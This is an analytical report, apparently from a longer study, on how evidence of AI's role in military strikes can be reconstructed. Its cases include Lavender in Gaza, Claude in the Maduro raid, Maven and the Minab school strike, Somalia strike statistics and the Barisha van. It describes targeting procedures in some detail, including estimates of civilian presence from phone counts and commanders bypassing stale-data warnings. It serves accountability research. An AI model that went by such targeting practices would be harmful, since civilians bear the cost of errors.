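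### What later reporting confirmed and changed

According to Fortune (2024), +972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. The two publications' articles therefore do not independently confirm each other, although a second group of editors looked at the testimony.

The Washington Post provided a better test 14 months into the war, drawing on some documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of these people described Lavender's scoring, and the factors they said raise a score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, closely match Abraham's list. Another said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

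The newspaper gives a less stark account of how long the reviews took, with analysts spending between three minutes and five hours vetting a recommendation from The Gospel or Lavender. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division then attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but that the military then "sometimes cut all the work".

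This changes who is to blame. If Abraham's sources are right, commanders dropped the requirement to check, but if the newspaper's are right, a weaker requirement remained and some soldiers ignored it. Practice may also have varied between units and from week to week. Since nearly all the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether some of the same officers spoke to both Abraham and the newspaper.

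The two accounts also differ on how the tools fit together. The newspaper describes The Gospel as an umbrella system that incorporates Lavender's estimates, while Abraham and the IDF treat them as separate tools, with Lavender concerned with people and The Gospel with buildings. An investigator who found "Gospel" in a log would first have to ask what the unit meant by it.

The most important passage for reconstructing a decision concerns reports to senior commanders, which did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew which it was. A commander could therefore testify truthfully that he did not know whether AI had contributed to a strike he approved.

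The newspaper also learned of an internal audit which found that some of the Arabic-processing software failed to recognize key slang. One person gave the example of "batikh" (watermelon), which Hamas members often used as a code word for a bomb. The software could not distinguish conversations about bombs from ones about fruit. An audit is a document with a date and a method, unlike an officer's memory of a mistranslation, and a court or parliament could request it by name.

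Some documents become public without a leaker. Human Rights Watch (2024) based its review of Israeli digital tools partly on material that the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake, including the personal data of Gaza residents. Nobody selected this material to make a point, so it avoids one bias common in leaks, but it is still limited to what someone happened to upload.

### The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro

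The evidence is much thinner for the US operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, two sources said the military used Claude during the active operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether the military used it through Palantir. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, but "during the operation" could cover anything from reading images for the assault force to summarising messages in an office far away.

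Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in the raid. A source familiar with its talks with the Pentagon told Axios that the company was confident the military had always followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so this confidence must come from what its customers and partners tell it.

The argument that followed was about a question somebody at Anthropic may have asked. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) relays the most detailed account, from The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Emil Michael later gave another version in a declaration in the court case.

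| Account | Who spoke to whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Senior administration official, to Axios | Anthropic, to someone the official did not name | Asked whether the raid had used its software |
| The Hill, relayed by Gioino | A top Anthropic official, to a senior Palantir executive | Questioned how the raid had used Claude |
| Michael's declaration | An unnamed Anthropic executive, to a software vendor | Questioned the propriety of using Claude in an operation |
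| Anthropic | Nobody, outside routine technical discussions | Expressed no concerns |

According to The Hill, the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. The administration official similarly concluded that Anthropic "might not approve" if the raid had used its software.

All four versions could describe the same conversation. An Anthropic manager might have asked Palantir in a regular call whether Claude had performed well in Venezuela, meaning it as a technical question, and a nervous executive might have heard it as a warning. The message would then have passed through at least two more people before it reached a reporter. Anthropic's denial makes an exception for "routine discussions on strictly technical matters", which is broad enough to cover such a call.

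The court record doesn't settle the question. Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what she calls the "Operation Incident" without naming the operation or the vendor. She could not tell what the executive's concern was, and she noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. It is undisputed that Amodei told the department, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation.

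This last point seems to contradict Anthropic's statement to both Axios and Gioino that it had not discussed specific operations with the department, but Amodei may well have given his assurance later, at his meeting with Hegseth on 24 February. Gioino's article appeared on 21 February, and the order takes the assurance from the same written declaration that describes the meeting.

Everyone involved had something to gain from their own version of the quarrel. The official spoke while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up its limits, Anthropic had its contract to protect, and Palantir needed both the Pentagon and Anthropic. The basic claim that the military used Claude deserves more trust than any account of the quarrel, because neither side has denied it and the quarrel makes little sense without it.

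### Who talks, and what they know

Insiders told reporters what officers wanted from a tool and how they ordinarily used it, which billing records can't show. One soldier described a method to the Post in enough detail that outsiders can check the reasoning without knowing who he is. To estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. The software showed a green light if the result was 25 percent or less. For example, 2,400 phones and 10,000 residents would give 24 percent and a green light. But if only half of the people still there had a working phone, which is plausible where there are many children and little electricity, 48 percent of the residents would still be present.

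One truthful officer is enough to establish that an order existed, but it is much harder to learn from interviews how common a practice was, because the people who talk may not be typical. In a hypothetical targeting centre with 300 analysts, 30 have seen colleagues skip the checks. If 20 percent of those 30 talk to a reporter, but only 1 percent of the other 270 do, six of the roughly nine sources will describe skipped checks. Readers would think the practice was normal, although only one analyst in ten had seen it. The bias can also run the other way, because officers who skipped the checks themselves may fear prosecution and keep quiet. In Israel it is a crime even to describe military technology without approval.

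The sources' motives also differ. Some of the Post's sources were former commanders who had opposed Sariel's emphasis on AI and partly blamed it for the failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They had reason to stress the software's faults, but they were well placed to know about them. B. defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," he said. Critics and enthusiasts both have reason to exaggerate how much the software did, as does an officer who would rather not think of the deaths as his own decision, while the military has reason to play it down.

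Admissions that make the speaker look bad deserve more weight. One of Abraham's sources, who had nothing obvious to gain from the admission, said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

But that officer probably couldn't name many of the 1,200, or say which of them died. Militaries divide the work so that few people can follow one output through to a strike. An analyst may remember a strange transcript but never learn what happened to the man in it. The officer in the target room knows which house the aircraft hit but has only a summary of the reasons. The officer who told the Associated Press about the mistranslated "payment" and the list of exam candidates could trace each error to a particular file because he caught it. When nobody catches an error, the people who handled the file have no reason to remember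 it, and there may be nobody who can trace it.

A reporter can still ask a source for the date, the unit and the name of the program, even if the source doesn't know how the case ended. With those details, someone with access to the military's records would know where to search.

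## The military investigation of the Minab school strike

A missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The US military's investigators, unlike journalists, could search the targeting databases and question the people involved. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that they would interview everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon has not released them. The public has had to rely on officials who described parts of the inquiry to reporters, and on outsiders who studied images of the site.

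### The strike and the death toll

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons on the first morning of the US and Israeli air campaign. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles, whereas a UN fact-finding mission counted two hits on the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in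 strikes on Minab* (2026). Both counts may be right, because Just Security thinks the third missile probably landed nearby.

Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, according to The New York Times (2026). In March, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) put the reported number at 168, including pupils, teachers and other staff. An Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, attributes the same total to Iranian state media. But Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites the same media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. The figure of 168 children may have been a total mistaken for a count of children.

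The UN mission's count is lower. It attributed at least 178 deaths to two US strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. About 120 of the dead in Minab were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

### Identifying the building and the missile

Satellite images show roughly when the building stopped being part of the base. The New York Times found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, so anyone with an internet connection could have seen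 signs of a school about nine years before the strike.

The case that the United States struck the school rests on the type of missile used. Weapons experts who studied pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, according to Just Security. A video from Iran's Mehr News Agency also shows a Tomahawk, but the investigative group Bellingcat determined that it hit the naval base, so the video alone doesn't prove what hit the school. However, missiles hit the school and the base at around the same time, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks.

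President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he suggested, without evidence, that images of the fragments could be "AI generated". But Cohen's sources said that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the US was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

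### March: an out-of-date label

The New York Times reported the preliminary findings on 11 March. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had sent Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the mistake, or whether the DIA had newer information.

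They had also examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti's sources said more firmly that human analysts were to blame because they had missed changes in the satellite images. The sources were former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign, and much of what they described is how the military normally handles this kind of target. For example, they said a reviewer who noticed something odd would have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. They did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

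The dates support part of this account. The label dates from when the building belonged to the base, so it is probably from 2016 or earlier. Project Maven began in 2017, and Claude reached classified networks years later, so neither is likely to have created the label. The CIA made a similar mistake without either in 1999, when it used outdated maps and identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people.

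But software that played no part in the original mistake could still have helped carry it through to the strike. The March reports contain little about that possibility.

### July: bypassed warnings and an unread note

In July, CNN reported that the platform in which military staff develop targets had built-in alerts to verify old intelligence again, and three sources said that officials had ignored them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes the report. Cohen adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

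An invented example shows why commanders might be tempted to leave such warnings unchecked. Suppose 600 of 1,000 planned targets carry a warning about old data, and 10 of those 600 are no longer military sites. Each warning is correct about the age of the data, but 590 of the 600 targets, or 98 percent, are still valid. Checking all 600 at half an hour each would take 300 hours, or one long day for 30 analysts. That seems like little work to find 10 civilian buildings, but a commander who has seen hundreds of warnings about targets that turned out to be valid may disagree.

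An analyst flagged the change at Minab in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. The system centres on MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

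The Decoder, citing The New York Times, also says that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from early 2019, when the school already had its own entrances and a play area. It would have shown most of what a newer picture would, so its age does not fully explain why the school was hit. Either nobody looked at the picture carefully, or those who did trusted the label more.

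The Los Angeles Times also asked about vetting, which US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting.

These reports shift some of the blame from the analysts to the commanders and the people responsible for the databases. As summarised, neither newspaper's account includes AI among the causes of the mistake itself.

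### September: Maven's recommendation

Bloomberg's account in September was the first to do so in any detail. Its sources were people involved in the internal review, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They confirmed that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility. They also said that Maven had included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

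People who took part in the review should know more than people who heard a briefing on its early findings, so this account is better evidence than the March ones of what the investigators eventually concluded. It's still anonymous testimony about a document nobody outside the government has seen, and "recommended" could mean several things. Maven might have ranked the school's site above others because of its supposed importance. Or an officer might have asked for every IRGC naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz and Maven listed those in the database, which would make the "recommendation" little more than a search result.

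Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and that commanders decide on strikes. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since Bloomberg doesn't claim that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very probably right, but that person may have been choosing from Maven's list.

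The March and September accounts are hard to reconcile on only one point. In March officials thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible, but in September people involved in the review thought colleagues had relied on it too much. The investigators may have learned more in the meantime. The two groups may also have answered different questions, since an official asked whether AI caused the error might think only of where the label came from. Some sources may also have wanted to protect their own part of the system. The DIA's staff have reason to stress the commanders' haste, and people at Central Command have reason to blame the DIA's data or the software.

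### The five questions

The table puts the accounts to the five questions about an AI tool's part in an operation.

| Question | March | July | September | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the tool available? | Yes, Maven with Claude | No new information | Yes, Maven | Answered |
| Did anyone use it in this operation? | Not clear for this target | No new information | Yes, Maven | Answered by anonymous sources only |
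| For which task? | Claude helped to identify points of interest in general | No new information | Maven recommended sites to attack | Partly answered for Maven, unknown for Claude |
| Did its output enter the target file? | The label came from the DIA | The old label stayed in the database | Recommendations entered the target process | Unknown |
| Did the output change the decision? | Officials thought AI an unlikely cause | Commanders put speed first | Some staff trusted Maven too much | Disputed |

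Claude's part is the least clear. The Decoder and The New York Times disagree, as earlier accounts did, on whether Claude suggested targets, and neither connects it to the school. If the site had been on a target list for years, as Albergotti's sources think likely, the military would not have needed Claude to suggest it. Somebody may have asked Claude to summarise documents about the base, but no published account mentions this.

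On the last question, Bloomberg's sources described the attitude of "some" staff. An investigator would want to know whether any of them worked on the Minab strike, because trusting the software too much may have been common at Central Command without affecting this target.

### How old data and AI can both be causes

The old label explains why the military listed the building as a target, but not why nobody found the mistake in time. AI could have contributed to that failure. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven imported the DIA's label without a check and lent it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who would have questioned an entry in a database from the 1980s might accept the same entry when it appears as one of a thousand markers on a modern map.

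The two contributions can be separated with a simple formula. Let N be the number of targets, s the share of them that the database wrongly labels as military, and c the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch. The expected number of strikes on wrongly labelled sites is

N × s × (1 − c)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 percent of the labels in a database are wrong. If staff prepare 200 targets and catch 90 percent of the mistakes, they will hit 0.2 wrong sites on average. If they use the same database to prepare 1,000 targets in the same time and catch only half of the mistakes, they will hit 5. Correcting the database until only 0.1 percent of the labels were wrong would reduce that 5 to 0.5.

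At Minab, stale data raised s. Maven may have raised N, since O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel used it to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Too much confidence in its recommendations would have lowered c. The decision to bypass the warnings and the absence of the civilian-harm specialists also lowered c, and neither required AI. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a large improvement in any one of them might have saved the school, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

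AI could also have raised c. Albergotti argues that a deeper look at the satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target lists with services such as Google Maps. So the military may have relied too much on AI to draw up the list and also used too little AI to check it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI just copies what the military already does, he said, "it can speed up that type of error."

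### The records that mattered

Reporters have described many of the records an investigator would need, though they have published almost none of them.

| Record | What reporters have learned | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA's database entry | It labelled the school as a military target | Who last reviewed the label, and when |
| Satellite images | They were reportedly seven years old | Whether reviewers could have seen that it was a school |
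| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them | Whether one covered this building, and who overrode it |
| The analyst's 2019 note | It was in an unconnected tool | Who could have read it |
| Maven's recommendations for the first day | They included the school's site | Whether Maven ranked the site or just listed it |
| Vetting and approval papers | It is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting | What the commander saw before approving the strike |
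| Missile launch times | Nothing | Whether anyone could have reassessed the target between the hits |

An investigator could learn more by comparing the dates and times on these records than from any single record. If Central Command had approved the school's site before Maven produced its list, the recommendation came too late to influence the choice. The case for Maven's influence would be much stronger if planners added the site minutes after Maven recommended it.

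An investigator should also check whether the warnings appeared in Maven. Published accounts place them in the "target-development platform" or in "critical databases", and it's not clear how either was connected to Maven's map. If Maven imported the label but not the warning, an officer who used only Maven would have seen nothing wrong, and the fault would lie partly in the software's design. If the warning was on the officer's screen, the software worked in that respect and the officer ignored the warning.

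The missile times also matter to a separate legal concern, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Just Security points out that this concern arises if staff knew the result of the first hit before they released the later missiles, or if nobody was in a position to reassess.

### The UN mission's findings

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report on the strike and on Iran's repression of protesters. The mission's three independent experts worked from satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis, official Iranian statements and interviews with 73 people. Their investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the naval base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The mission concluded from this that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and that neither a stray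 missile nor an attack on the base explained the damage.

This finding is compatible with the US not knowing that the building was a school, because someone who believes a building is part of a naval base can aim at it and hit it exactly. It therefore fits the preliminary US finding that the building carried its own military label. It also helps investigators, because a missile aimed at this building needed its coordinates, which somebody must have entered or approved.

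The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The quoted passage relies on civil society organisations to explain how the mistake happened. They thought the most likely explanation was failures to verify the target, including the use of outdated intelligence. The mission's own evidence, such as photographs of the damage, was good for establishing where the missiles landed but couldn't show what officers at Central Command saw on their screens.

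In an article published before the reports about the warnings, Just Security took a more cautious view of the law. It argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error from stale data falls well short of that. It said commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the label was wrong. It considered a prosecution for dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, since that doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a civilian building.

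The warnings could change this assessment, depending on what they contained. A general notice that much of the data on Iran was old would show that commanders knew of a risk and accepted it, which supports a finding of recklessness, but it would not show that they knew about the school. A warning attached to the school's own entry would be stronger evidence, and the analyst's note would be stronger still if any commander had read it.

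The US State Department rejected the report, and a White House spokesperson called the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, "unserious". CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases, though its findings could eventually serve as evidence in international courts.

### Changes to Maven and to targeting

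Central Command changed its procedures before the investigation became public. By late September it had strengthened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, and had added more publicly available information about civilian activity around them. It had also worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

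These changes are indirect evidence of what the military thinks went wrong. It probably wouldn't have added a check for inconsistencies if Maven had already performed one well in February. But organisations also fix weaknesses they find while investigating something else, so the changes don't prove that a missing or inadequate check led to the strike.

The changes also don't fix two of the known failures. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong label stays there until a person changes it, and any other program that reads the database will receive the same label. A new flag also helps only if someone acts on it, and commanders bypassed the earlier system's warnings. If the new version flags hundreds of sites on the first day of another war, commanders will again be tempted to bypass the flags, unless the rules forbid striking a flagged site until someone has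 resolved the flag. None of the published descriptions of the changes mentions such a rule.

The changes make the February decision harder to reconstruct. The current version of Maven might well flag the school, but that would not show what the version in use on 28 February displayed. An investigator would need the old software, its settings and the database as it stood that day.

### The unpublished report

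The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general sent the findings to Central Command in April. That headquarters had ordered the strike, and by July it had held the report for about three months. A US official told Cohen that the delay was needed to examine the case further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

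Cohen's sources also complained that the military had skipped a standard step. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always carry out a third stage of damage assessment, in which they review all the relevant images and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered one for Minab. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time. One source disagreed and said the DIA's review could have served as evidence.

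The official's concern about independence was reasonable, because the DIA supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing a case it was involved in. But that is a better reason to give the review to someone else than to skip it. The sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, a similar DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

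Cohen's sources said Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with service members. Officers still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from what their colleagues had said about the mistake. Lewis told O'Connor that unless a military assesses the effects of operations involving AI, it can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

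The Pentagon has not released the investigation's findings, despite several promises and requests. In May Cooper told Congress the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump would not commit to releasing them and told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

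On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. If it does release them, the published version may omit the information most important for establishing AI's role. About two dozen senators have asked for an unclassified account of what happened and what went wrong. In that account, the Pentagon could blame old data and describe the new procedures while keeping Maven's list and the approval papers classified.

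## Strike statistics and other evidence gathered from outside

People outside the military can count strikes and deaths without waiting for the Pentagon's report. At Minab, satellite images and missile fragments helped them work out what hit the school, but not how the building got on a target list. Counts cover many strikes, so they might at least show whether civilians fared better or worse after the military started using an AI tool.

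### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military strikes, has data on US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. In November 2026 it published an analysis with the news site The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which compared the two years before Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia with the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The top three rows of the table give the results as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the bottom row is calculated by division.

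| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

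The increase from 1 in 7 strikes to 1 in 5 could be chance. One in seven of 64 is about 9 strikes, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference between the two rates is 6 percentage points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 64 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 153) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 17 points.

The results also depend on whose count we use. By early 2020, the US military had admitted to killing two civilians in Somalia in more than a decade (The Intercept, 2020). Both died in an April 2018 strike near El Buur. US Africa Command first said the strike killed no civilians, and took a year to correct this (The Intercept, 2019). In the official figures of the time, civilian deaths therefore rose from zero to two.

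Airwars has more than one count. Its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The minimum for the four years in the table is already 104, so the analysis probably includes strikes that Airwars is less sure the US carried out. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If Airwars searched local reports more thoroughly when it took over, some of the rise may only reflect better monitoring.

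### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Shabibi names all of these as possible contributors. Each could raise civilian deaths without any AI, so each is a confounder, another cause of the same outcome that changed at about the same time.

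Strike numbers over a longer period suggest that policy strongly affects how often the US strikes. Airwars counted 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden, according to Task & Purpose, although Maven spread through the military in the Biden years. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that Africa Command, with Trump back in office, had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by early December. Civilian harm also seems to have fallen under Biden. By August 2022 Airwars had identified civilian casualties in one of at least 16 strikes, and Kenya may have carried out that one, according to Common Dreams (2022). If Maven by itself made strikes more dangerous to civilians, the rate of civilian harm should have stayed high, assuming that analysts covering Somalia still used it.

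Researchers could separate the effect of the looser rules from that of the software a little better by looking at March to December 2017, when the US had the rules but not Maven. The analysis counts these nine months as part of the "before" period. The rules are the more likely cause if civilian harm had already risen by the summer of 2017, and a less likely one if it rose only in 2018. However, nine months of strikes is an even smaller sample.

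Maven was also barely used at first. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. The analysts soon stopped using it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the operators disconnected it altogether. A contractor later persuaded them to try again, and during a live raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

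For part of the "after" period, Maven was at the base but switched off. Suppose Maven contributed to one strike in five and raised the chance of civilian harm in those strikes by 10 percentage points. The overall rate would rise by only 2 points, too little to detect with a margin of error of 11 points.

The larger number of strikes may, however, be partly an effect of Maven and not just a confounder. Maven was meant to find more targets and find them faster, and Shabibi points out that the rise in strikes fits this aim. But the extra strikes would have nothing to do with Maven if the new rules merely let officers attack people they already knew about. The totals would be the same whether or not Maven found the extra targets, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

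Shabibi's conclusion is more careful than the headline. He finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. That seems right. Palantir told him that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures don't support this claim, but they can't refute it either, because more civilians might have died without Maven.

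### A comparison region and a list of strikes

A region where the rules changed but forces never used Maven would help separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change. This table uses invented figures for the share of strikes that harmed civilians.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region that received Maven | 14% | 21% | +7 points |
| Region that did not | 12% | 18% | +6 points |

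The rate rose by 6 points in the region without Maven, presumably because of the new rules. If the rules had the same effect in both regions, Maven accounts for only 1 point of the 7-point rise in the region with Maven. If the rate in the region without Maven had stayed at 12 percent, the estimate for Maven would be the full 7 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without Maven, which would be false if, for example, militants had moved into the towns in only one of them.

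Few regions without Maven are available for comparison. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, and Kraus writes that at least eight sites in Afghanistan used it in 2018. The Iran campaign doesn't provide a good comparison either, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, according to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

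A list of AI-assisted strikes would be much more useful than data from another region, because researchers could compare strikes with and without AI in the same country and month, under the same rules. They would still have to allow for units using Maven mainly on moving or hidden targets, which may be riskier for civilians whether or not AI is used. But the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years.

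The military may not be able to produce a complete list of the strikes in which it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore had described.

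The two answers are inconsistent, since someone who can't tell whether AI was used has a poor basis for denying it. Perhaps the press office didn't ask the people who run Maven. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets. For older strikes, somebody would probably have to reconstruct the list from the system's records. Newer strikes may be easier to identify. In 2025 the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If staff keep that label when they copy a product into a target folder, the military could search for it.

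### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a Syrian farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a friend's van. They drove through the village of Barisha, where US special forces were raiding the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. US aircraft fired on the van and killed Barakat's two friends, and he lost his right hand.

The public learned about the strike in stages. In December 2019 a US official told NPR (2019) that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on US helicopters. NPR sued the Pentagon in 2021 and eventually obtained a redacted copy of the military's 2020 review. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports that troops saw the van approach an intersection at 11:26 p.m. and that an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it at 11:27. At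 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The reviewers judged the men a threat because they did not heed the shots. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. An official email from 2020 acknowledged that nobody had fired from the van.

NPR's long account of this review doesn't mention AI. Maven's part became public only in 2026, more than six years after the raid, when Manson's book reported that Maven's software had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The Pentagon reopened the case before the book came out but never released the results.

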